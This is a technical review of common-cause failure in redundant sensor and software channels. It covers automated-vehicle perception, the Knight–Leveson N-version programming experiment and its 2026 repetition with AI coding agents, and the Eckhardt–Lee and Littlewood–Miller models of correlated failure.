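# Common-cause failure across diverse sensors and independently trained perception networks

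## Redundancy, diversity and common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more parts of a system fail. It matters most in systems that duplicate a part for safety, because the duplicate is only useful if it still works when the original fails. Engineers have long tried to protect against such failures by making the duplicates differ. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, names railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection among the areas that have used differently designed software for the same task. Automated vehicles similarly carry several kinds of sensor, and often several neural networks, so that one can detect what another misses. The safety benefit depends on how often they fail together.

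A car may carry a camera, a lidar and a radar. The camera forms an image from the light that reaches it, while the lidar sends out laser light and measures distance from what comes back. The radar does the same with radio waves, and also measures an object's speed and direction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of each. The camera gives the most information about what an object is, but only an indirect estimate of its distance, and glare or poor light can ruin the image. Lidar captures accurate three-dimensional shapes but loses accuracy when fog, rain or snow scatters the beam. Radar works well in darkness and bad weather, but echoes that bounce off the surroundings can make it detect objects that are not there.

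A perception network is a model trained on example data to detect objects, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, from pixels, laser returns or radar echoes. A car may have one such network or several.

### What counts as a failure

Safety engineers distinguish faults from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the underlying cause. Between them is an error, an incorrect state inside the system that may or may not reach the output. A cracked lens is a fault, and the smeared image it produces is an error. A failure occurs only if the car then does not report a cyclist in the smeared part of the image. Faults can lie dormant for years. If a network's training data included no overturned lorries, the fault is present on every journey,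 but nobody may notice it until the car encounters one.

A car can also fail when every part is working, for instance in fog. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers electronics that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers sensors and algorithms that work as built but aren't good enough for the conditions. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both. This wider sense is useful for discussing joint failure because fog can disable two healthy sensors, just as a power cut can.

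A perception system can miss an object that is there (a false negative) or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is not (a false positive). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls a false positive that endangers safety a "ghost". Misses are the greater worry, though a false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a motorway is dangerous too. It is not always clear what counts as a miss. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the examples of an object a mile away that a sensor does not pick up and an object that it identifies in 59 frames out of 60.

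Any failure rate depends on what counts as a failure, and a sensible definition ties the failure to its consequence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) counts a sensor as having missed a pedestrian if it does not detect the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.

Their paper describes the safety method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Engineers use the term "channel" for a chain from sensor to output that performs the task by itself. The paper's simplified example design has three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar. Each one tracks objects with its own neural network, checks whether any of them has come too close, and if so sends its own request for emergency braking. A single network that takes in data from all three sensors and outputs one list of objects is only one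 channel by this definition, so even if it is excellent, there is no other channel to catch its mistakes.

### Doing the same job, or doing it differently

Redundancy means that a second channel does the same job, so the system can carry on when one fails. Diversity means that the second channel does the job differently. A car with two identical computers running the same network on the same images has redundancy but no diversity. If one computer burns out, the other carries on, but if the network cannot pick out a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, both copies will miss that pedestrian. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction. Identical channels suit physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently, whereas a design fault that the same input triggers every time calls for separate designs.

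*Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes functional diversity, a stronger form in which the channels also measure different physical quantities. Its example is a nuclear reactor with one shutdown program that uses temperature and another that uses pressure. A car with separate camera, lidar and radar channels applies the same principle.

Complementarity is easy to mistake for redundancy. Two sensors are complementary when each supplies what the other lacks, so neither can replace the other. A camera can tell a red traffic light from a green one, while a lidar can measure the distance to the junction more accurately. If the camera fails, the lidar cannot read the light. The same two sensors may well be redundant for a different task, such as detecting a lorry ahead.

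*On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "incomplete redundancy" for sensors that overlap only in part and whose performance varies with the conditions. For example, a car with three sensors that can detect pedestrians may in effect have two on an unlit road at night. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) concludes that engineers should judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

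### The multiplication rule

Two channels fail independently, in the statistical sense, if knowing that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has. The probabilities then multiply. Reliability engineers usually count failures per demand, a demand being an occasion on which a safety system has to act, which here means an obstacle in the car's path. Suppose that a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If their misses are independent, then

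P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses) = 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Two fairly ordinary channels make an extraordinary pair, and this is much of the attraction of redundancy. It all hangs on the independence, though. The version of the rule that always holds is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed).

The last factor concerns only the obstacles that the camera missed, which are unlikely to be typical. If the lidar misses one in 100 of them, the pair fails once in a million demands. That is a hundred times as often as if the channels failed independently, although each channel still misses only one obstacle in 10,000 overall. If the lidar misses all of them, it adds no protection.

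Littlewood and colleagues note that a pair in which either channel can trigger the safety action cannot miss more demands than either channel alone. This pair's true miss rate therefore lies between zero and one in 10,000, and testing the channels one at a time cannot narrow that range. Littlewood and colleagues also expect even functionally diverse channels to fail together more often than independence would predict, because the difficulty of the task varies from one demand to the next.

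### How the outputs combine

A car with more than one channel needs a rule for what to do when the channels disagree. The table shows the results of three rules if each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000, raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 occasions when the road is clear, and fails independently of the others.

| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| its only channel reports an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
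| either of two channels does | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 5,000 |
| both of two channels do | about 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| at least two of three channels do | about 1 in 33 million | about 1 in 33 million |

Compared with a single channel, acting on a detection from either of two channels reduces misses but doubles false alarms, while requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. Two-out-of-three voting keeps each error rate nearly as low as the better of those two rules does, but it needs a third channel.

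The best rule depends on whether stopping is safe. Bishop compares a majority vote of three programs with a "fail-safe pair", which takes the safe action whenever its two programs disagree. If each program has a 90% chance of containing no faults, the pair is safe with a probability of 0.99 and the majority vote with 0.97. The pair suits a shutdown system, but a car on a motorway cannot make an emergency stop every time its sensors disagree. Werling and colleagues regard two-out-of-three voting as a suitable compromise for cars because a mistake in one channel cannot cause a missed stop or a needless one.

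For three channels with miss probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, again assuming independence, they give the probability that the vote misses as

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

In their illustration, three sensors miss none, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians respectively. Adjusted for the small sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the formula gives a system miss probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. They assume independence "in this first analysis" because the sensors work on different principles, and they model the dependence later in the paper.

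Under two-out-of-three voting, a single cause that makes two channels miss an object can prevent braking even if the third channel detects it. Radar and lidar algorithms, for example, reportedly sometimes struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background, which makes them more likely to miss a stopped car at the same time. The camera may still detect the stopped car. Under an either-channel rule, that detection would trigger the brakes, but under two-out-of-three voting the vehicle would keep going.

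### Common cause, cascade and coincidence

A joint failure is any input on which two or more channels fail, whether or not they fail in the same way. Some joint failures are coincidences, as when a stone cracks the camera's lens and the lidar's laser happens to wear out on the same drive. Multiplying the channels' individual failure probabilities accounts only for these coincidences.

In a cascade, one channel's failure causes the other to fail, as when a faulty lidar floods the car's data network and blocks the radar's messages. ISO distinguishes this from common-cause failure, in which several elements fail "directly from a single specific event or root cause". When fog defeats the camera and the lidar together, neither failure causes the other. The distinction matters because barriers such as separate wiring can stop a cascade but don't protect against fog. Werling and colleagues think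 technical measures can often deal with common causes that are hardware or software faults. When the cause is a limit on what the sensors can perceive, they think that using different sensor principles can reduce the shared influence but not remove it.

Even a small shared cause produces far more joint failures than coincidence does. In the earlier example, two channels each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If a tenth of those misses come from a condition that defeats both channels, the pair fails about once in 100,000 demands, which is a thousand times the rate given by multiplying their individual miss rates.

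Joint misses are also hard for the car's own systems to detect. ISO uses the term common-mode failure for elements that fail in the same way, and gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift by a similar amount, the comparison detects nothing. Comparing two channels that miss the same pedestrian also detects nothing, because both report an empty road, whereas two false alarms agree only if they report an object in the same place.

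### Where common causes enter

The classification by Possenti and colleagues covers hardware, environment, calibration, embedded software and combinations of these, but not errors by the perception network. A search for common causes must also cover the training of the networks and continue to the point where the channels are combined.

| Point of entry | Example | Why a second channel may not help |
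|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fog lowers the contrast of the camera image and scatters the lidar beam | Both sensors work through the same air |
| Shared hardware | One power supply feeds several sensors | All of them lose power together |
| Training data and labels | Annotators leave half-hidden pedestrians unlabelled | Every network trained on those labels can learn the same omission |
| Requirements | The specification does not mention overturned vehicles | Each team can faithfully build in the same gap |
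| Processing after the channels meet | A defect in the voting software discards valid braking requests | The channels' correct outputs never reach the brakes |

There is old evidence that flawed requirements can cause common faults in diverse programs. Bishop reviews an experiment at the German nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe that produced three versions of a reactor shutdown program, in three languages, from one specification. The specification accounted for only 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Coding mistakes tended to be found early, while gaps and ambiguities in the specification led programmers to make wrong choices, sometimes the same ones.

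To counter common-cause failures from training data, Werling and colleagues train the radar, lidar and camera networks on independent datasets and check the training and evaluation tools for errors. This removes some sources of shared mistakes, but it would not help if the people labelling each dataset omitted the same thing for the same reason, such as a common labelling guide.

The last row differs slightly from the others because the channels themselves may all have been right. It belongs in the table because a defect at that point undoes the benefit of every channel at once. In the BMW example, Werling and colleagues judge the braking vote and the component that can override normal driving to be simple enough to treat as working exactly as specified. They also neglect errors in the estimate of where the lane runs, which the system needs to decide whether a detected vehicle is in the way.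 If that estimate were wrong, all three channels could detect a stopped car correctly and still place it outside the lane.

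## Independent development: the Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition with AI coding agents

An obvious way to keep several channels from sharing a design fault is to develop them separately, since teams that never communicate seem unlikely to make the same mistake. Algirdas Avižienis, first author of the taxonomy of faults and failures in the previous section, began building a method on this idea at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 1975. In N-version programming, N teams write separate programs from one specification, a computer runs all of them on the same input, and a vote decides the output. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avižienis (1990) traces the idea to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner about Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers", preferably ones that used different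 methods.

The "fundamental conjecture" of multi-version programming was that independent programming "will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. It is hard to see what experiment could refute this, because "greatly" has no number attached. Statistical independence is a stronger claim that an experiment can test, and engineers need it to hold if they want to multiply the versions' failure rates. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment whose main purpose was to test it. The result mattered because advocates expected voting to make up for less reliable programs and so save on testing. Knight and Leveson mention one suggestion that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order.

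### The 1986 experiment

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program in Pascal. The task came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar points and tests them against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results using rules also supplied in the input to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile.

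Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project among themselves and answered their questions only by email. They also rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment with the same task. A flawed specification can put the same fault into several programs, as happened in the Karlsruhe experiment.

Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The cases were different for each program, since a common set would have tended to filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. Most of those outputs were intermediate results, and only one was the launch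 decision. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of use, because in service the radar picture would seldom change much between scans.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. On average, a program failed on 702 of the million inputs, or 0.07%. One program, version 22, accounted for half of all failures.

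### Ten times as many joint failures as predicted

Even independent programs would sometimes fail together by coincidence. The two least reliable programs, versions 3 and 22, failed on 2,297 and 9,656 of the million inputs, so by the multiplication rule they should have failed together about 22 times. Adding up the predictions for all 351 pairs gives about 128. That sum counts an input more than once if three or more programs fail on it, and correcting for this brings the prediction to about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson used the equivalent formula

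P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, also gives 127.

The experiment produced 1,255 such inputs, about ten times the number predicted. Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51, meaning the observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. (Their z implies a prediction nearer 126, too small a difference to matter.) A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

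Failures shared by larger groups of programs departed even further from independence. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, fewer than one of the million inputs should have caused three or more to fail, but 704 did. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

The dependence varied widely between pairs of programs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would hardly ever have failed together. Version 20 would have been worthless as a backup for version 8, even though its author studied at a different university and the program was right 99.9% of the time. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any program from Virginia. Similar teaching does not obviously explain the joint failures, since every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary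 analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

### How the programs came to fail together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one common mistake, four students compared the cosines of two angles where several launch conditions required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes near 0 and 180 degrees. Between 179.97 and 180 degrees, it changes by about one part in seven million. The required comparison function ignored very small differences, so two distinct angles could count as equal.

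More than one programmer also missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at one end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. These programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail on 231 test inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

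Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to their underlying faults and found that some apparently different logical errors also led to correlated failures. They attribute this to special cases that are difficult to handle in several parts of the solution. For instance, three points that almost lie on a line are awkward for a calculation with angles and also for one with circles, so two programmers can go wrong on the same input at different steps.

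Bishop describes another way in which unrelated faults can coincide, which he calls error masking. Suppose that an output is "yes" if at least one of many conditions holds. A program that wrongly evaluates one condition as false still gives the right answer whenever another condition holds. Its mistake can only show on inputs where none of the others does, and those are largely the same inputs for every program. Let P₀ be the fraction of inputs that leave mistakes exposed in this way, and let two programs make unrelated internal errors with probabilities a and b. Then:

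- the first program visibly fails with probability aP₀, and the second with probability bP₀
- both visibly fail with probability abP₀
- independence would predict abP₀ × P₀, so joint failures are 1/P₀ times as common as predicted.

If internal errors are masked on nine inputs in ten, joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts, however rare the errors are. The launch-interceptor task uses a lot of "at least one" logic, where masking works somewhat differently. Bishop estimates that its effect there could still be a factor of ten to a hundred, and suggests that the task may be "something of a 'worst case'". A tenfold excess of joint failures may therefore partly reflect the choice of problem.

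### The critics and the later experiments

Avižienis and several of his former students rejected the 1986 result. He thought the numbers measured only a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". He regarded N-version programming as a rigorous process, with written rules to isolate the teams, a strict protocol for communicating with them and a specification that leaves them as much freedom as possible. Knight and Leveson answered the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

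They accepted that professionals might produce different results, but saw no reason to expect fewer joint failures. One participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that program's failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none, though this is only an anecdote. Bishop reviews an experiment that gives the critics some support. Experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program, and comparing the three programs revealed no design or coding faults. All the faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification, and two of them each occurred in two programs. The teams' experience seems to have prevented common faults in design and coding, but not those caused by the specification.

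Knight and Leveson pointed out that their process isolated the students in the same way as the UCLA experiments, and that some of the students were also 3,000 miles apart. They also questioned the evidence that a stricter process had done better. In a UCLA study of flight-control software, six teams used six languages and produced very few identical faults. But according to Knight and Leveson, the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results in such detail that the designs were practically the same. The study also counted identical faults and did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs.

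The third objection was that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 cases served only to screen out unsuitable programs. More testing would certainly have removed some faults, but it is less clear whether it would have removed the shared faults, because people who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. In the UCLA study, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair, and later testing found only five more, including another identical pair.

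The best answer to the critics came from a separate NASA experiment that involved one of them, John Kelly. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. Knight and Leveson report that the development method closely resembled UCLA's, and that the NASA group also had to reject the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Bishop sees little scope for error masking in this task, so masking cannot be the only cause of dependence.

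The specification probably contributed to the joint failures. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reproduces more than 200 questions that the NASA developers asked about it, and according to Bishop, many of the near-identical faults came from misunderstanding the specification or the problem. But he also describes two dissimilar faults that often caused joint failures. Both were in the part of the program that detects broken sensors and tended to show when a sensor's status changed.

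Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, describe a second attempt at the NASA task. (Lyu was one of the critics of the 1986 study.) Thirty-four teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the program in C in 2002, working from a corrected specification. Thirty of the programs passed all 100,000 random tests. The other four failed 618, 2,760, 2 and 1,351 times. If those failures were independent, about 62 joint failures would be expected, and 57 occurred.

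These programs would pass the test of independence that Knight and Leveson applied in 1986. However, a group of programs can look independent in total when particular pairs are not, because opposite departures offset each other. One pair here failed together 25 times, compared with eight expected under independence, while another never failed together, compared with 17 expected. Four failing programs are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a clear specification and careful testing can greatly reduce joint failures.

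### What voting gained

The 1986 experiment tested whether the programs failed independently, and Knight and Leveson said explicitly that their result did not mean that N-version programming doesn't work. In their reply, they give an average failure rate of 0.00004 for units of three programs, against 0.0007 for single programs. The counts of joint failures in the original paper allow a closer comparison. Averaged over all 2,925 possible triples, a majority failed on about 37 inputs per million, which is 19 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average triple would have failed on about one input per million, more than 600 times less often than the average single program. Voting greatly improved reliability, but assuming independence would have understated the triples' failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

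Estimates of the gain vary more for the NASA programs. Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of 0.006 for single programs and 0.0002 for triples, a thirtyfold reduction. Bishop cites an unbiased estimate of only a fourfold reduction, and Cai and colleagues give a range of 80-fold to 330-fold.

Cai and colleagues calculate a gain of about 15,000-fold for their own programs by dividing the 57 joint failures by the number of possible triples. But each pair of programs belongs to 32 different triples, and under majority voting a joint failure of the pair makes all 32 fail. Counting these failures reduces the gain to roughly 450-fold. That is still impressive, but it depends heavily on 30 of the 34 programs never having failed.

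The 1986 study was also limited to one problem, and its programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, whereas a real-time system may have millions. Knight and Leveson thought that few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions, which would make small programs a realistic subject. It is harder to say whether a project would gain more by spending the money for extra versions on testing or formally verifying a single one. When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, they knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with the alternatives.

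### The repetition with AI coding agents

AI coding agents have made it easier to produce extra versions. An agent takes a written task, writes a program, runs it and corrects it with little or no human help. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The systems ran 23 language models between them, and each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts did not deliver the required program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-case acceptance test. The researchers tested the remaining 48 programs on a million random inputs, using the same definition of failure as in 1986.

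| | Knight and Leveson, 1986 | Ron and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single program, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a voting triple, per million inputs | about 37 | 131 |

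Most of the AI-written programs never failed, and the average one failed less often than the average student program. But like the student programs, they did not fail independently. There were 429 joint failures, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20).

That figure understates the dependence. Ron and colleagues also calculated the failure correlation for each pair of programs, which is 1 if two programs fail on exactly the same inputs and about 0 if their failures are unrelated. It is defined only when both programs fail at least once, which leaves 210 pairs, and it was exactly 1 for 121 of them. The published counts imply that 16 programs, eight in Rust and four each in Pascal and Python, all failed on the same 419 inputs, which account for all but ten of the 429 joint failures.

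Changing the language or the agent made little difference. Identical failures occurred in 40 of 64 pairs written in the same language (63%) and 81 of 146 pairs in different languages (55%). They occurred in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%). Even a Rust program from one company's agent and a Python program from a competitor's may well contain the same fault.

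The dominant fault was in two of the 15 launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) almost lie on a line. A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit. It gives the right answer for any triangle without an obtuse angle, which helps to explain how the fault could go undetected in 200 random tests.

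Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis only partly supports this. The circle fault is a mistake in geometry, much like the forgotten 180-degree case of 1986, and the specification is unambiguous about what has to fit inside the circle. They do find an ambiguity in two other conditions, which concern angles. Some programs measured the angle on the opposite side from the reference program. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the comparison function ignores small differences. This closely resembles the cosine fault, which Knight and Leveson blamed on the programmers' weak understanding of numerical analysis. Whether or not the specification was at fault, programmers and AI agents forty years apart had trouble with the same kinds of geometry. The next section describes mathematical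 models of this pattern, in which some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Voting among the AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 per program to 130.99 per triple. Of the 17,296 possible triples, 11,844 never failed (68%, compared with 56% of single programs). Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice, but much of the improvement comes from outvoting a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average. Any triple with at least two of the 16 programs that share the common fault still fails on all 419 inputs, and about a quarter of all triples are of this kind.

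The average AI-written triple therefore failed more often than the average triple from 1986, although the individual AI-written programs failed less often. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reference programs and different random input generators. Still, voting reduced failures only threefold for the AI-written programs, compared with nineteenfold for the students' programs.

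None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test failed any of the million tests, so any one of them did better than the average triple. Nobody could have known this before the tests were run. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so another run might have produced a different ranking. They list overlapping training data and related models among the possible common influences on the programs, but the experiment could not separate these from the difficulty of the task.

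## Task difficulty: why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Students in 1986 and AI coding agents forty years later both had trouble with three points that almost lie on a line. Eckhardt and Lee had already set out the mathematics of such shared trouble spots in a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They proved that if some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts, even if their developers share nothing.

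The proof is about programs, but little in it is specific to software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that later work extended the same reasoning to other kinds of system.

### The Eckhardt–Lee result

A development process includes the specification, the kind of people who do the work, their tools and their tests. The same process could produce many different programs, each with its own probability. Building a program can be modelled as drawing one at random according to these probabilities. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x.

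A finished program either fails on input x or doesn't, so the randomness is in which program gets written. In the experiment with coding agents, 16 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so those inputs had a difficulty of about a third for that mix of agents and languages.

Suppose that two teams using the same process work separately, and that both programs then face the same randomly chosen demand.

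1. Either program fails with probability p = E[θ], the average difficulty of the demands, weighted by how often each one occurs.
2. On one particular demand x, the failure of the first program has no bearing on the second, because the teams had no contact. Both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. The demand is random, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all demands, written E[θ²].
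4. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Putting these together,

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product given by the multiplication rule. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult. Step 2 uses conditional independence, meaning that the failures are independent once the demand is fixed. In step 3 the failures are no longer independent overall, because a failure of the first program is evidence that the demand was hard, which makes the second program more likely to fail too.

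Failures of separately built programs are correlated when difficulty varies between inputs, whatever its average level. If every input caused half of all programs to fail, the programs would be very unreliable, but their failures would be independent. Eckhardt and Lee also consider a case where all programs handle most inputs correctly and a small percentage of programs fail on a small portion of the inputs. In this case, which is roughly what one would expect of a well-developed system, failures cannot be independent.

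### An example with fog

Suppose that two camera channels come from the same process. In clear weather, which accounts for 99% of demands, each misses an obstacle with probability 0.0001. In fog, which accounts for the other 1%, each misses with probability 0.1. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each kind of weather. Then:

- each channel misses with probability 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001099
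- both miss with probability 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001
- the multiplication rule predicts 0.001099² = 0.0000012.

The pair fails about 83 times as often as predicted, and almost all of its failures happen in fog. About 91% of each channel's misses also happen in fog. So if the first channel has just missed an obstacle, the car is probably in fog, and the second channel's chance of missing the same obstacle rises from 0.0011 to 0.091.

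Applying the multiplication rule separately to clear weather and fog works only if difficulty is constant within each category. Suppose the cameras never miss an obstacle in the thinner half of the fog but each miss one in five in the denser half. Each camera still misses a tenth of obstacles in fog, but the pair now fails together twice as often, with probability 0.0002. Dividing the dense fog further, by distance or by the colour of a pedestrian's coat, could raise the figure again.

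Keeping the car out of fog also removes the variation. In the original example, this reduces the joint failure probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, but it excludes 1% of the demands.

### What happens with a vote

Eckhardt and Lee focused mainly on majority voting. With three versions, the vote fails on an input of difficulty θ with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, and averaging this over all inputs gives the system's failure rate. They had no measurements of difficulty, so they assumed a plausible pattern in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, the hardest one in 100,000 cause a tenth of programs to fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000.

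Even this mild variation makes voting much less effective. A vote among five versions reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would reduce it more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

On inputs that defeat more than half of all programs, majority voting makes failure more likely. If an input defeats 60% of programs, a single program fails on it with probability 0.6, but a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.648, and this probability approaches 1 as more programs are added. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which a system is most reliable with seven programs and becomes less reliable with more.

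### Channels that find different inputs hard

The result so far assumes that both channels come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, dropped that assumption. Two processes A and B, which might use different languages, methods or sensors, have their own difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B. On a fixed demand, both channels fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over demands gives

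P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_A and p_B are the average difficulties. The covariance is positive if the two processes tend to find the same demands hard, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if what is hard for one tends to be easy for the other. With identical processes it becomes the variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

The table pairs the camera from the fog example with three possible partners. Each partner misses 0.0011 of obstacles overall, the same fraction as the camera.

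| Second channel | Miss probability in clear weather | Miss probability in fog | Joint misses per million demands | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera from the same process | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 83 times as many |
| Channel that fog does not affect | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 1.2 | the same |
| Channel that never misses in fog | 0.0011 | 0 | 0.11 | about a tenth as many |

If fog does not affect the second channel, its difficulty is constant and the covariance is zero. The multiplication rule is then correct, even though the camera still performs just as badly in fog. In clear weather, this second channel is eleven times worse than a second camera, but overall, pairing it with the camera is more than 80 times better than using two cameras. It could miss up to 9% of all obstacles before two cameras would be better. Diversity is valuable when it changes which inputs are hard,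 and a channel with a mediocre average miss rate may do this better than one with an excellent average.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller found it in an experiment with deliberately planted faults, but they consider that case rather contrived. They also report that the correlation was positive in the Knight–Leveson data.

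Mixing processes is still a sensible hedge. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative,

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]),

so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It may still be worse than the better of those two. If several processes are equally good and any one channel can trigger the safety action, Littlewood and Miller proved that spreading the channels evenly among the processes is best. With five channels and three processes, two A, two B and one C beat three A, one B and one C.

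They found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, which Werling and colleagues favour for cars. Diversity can make such a system fail more often. Suppose that three equally common conditions each defeat two of a car's three channels: the first defeats camera and lidar, the second lidar and radar, and the third camera and radar. Three identical copies of any one channel would fail in two of the conditions, but the diverse system would fail in all three because two of its channels fail each time.

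It is also hard to predict whether developing a system differently will change which inputs are hard. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, point out that developers seldom know the weaknesses of their methods in detail. They usually know about the mistakes people make, but it is hard to infer from those mistakes which demands the finished system will fail on. For example, using a different programming language may prevent some coding slips without changing which inputs cause trouble.

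### Measuring the dependence

Three numbers commonly describe how strongly two channels depend on each other. The failure correlation ρ, used in the previous section to compare AI-written programs, is the covariance of the two failure indicators divided by the product of their standard deviations. If both channels fail with probability p, the measures are related as follows:

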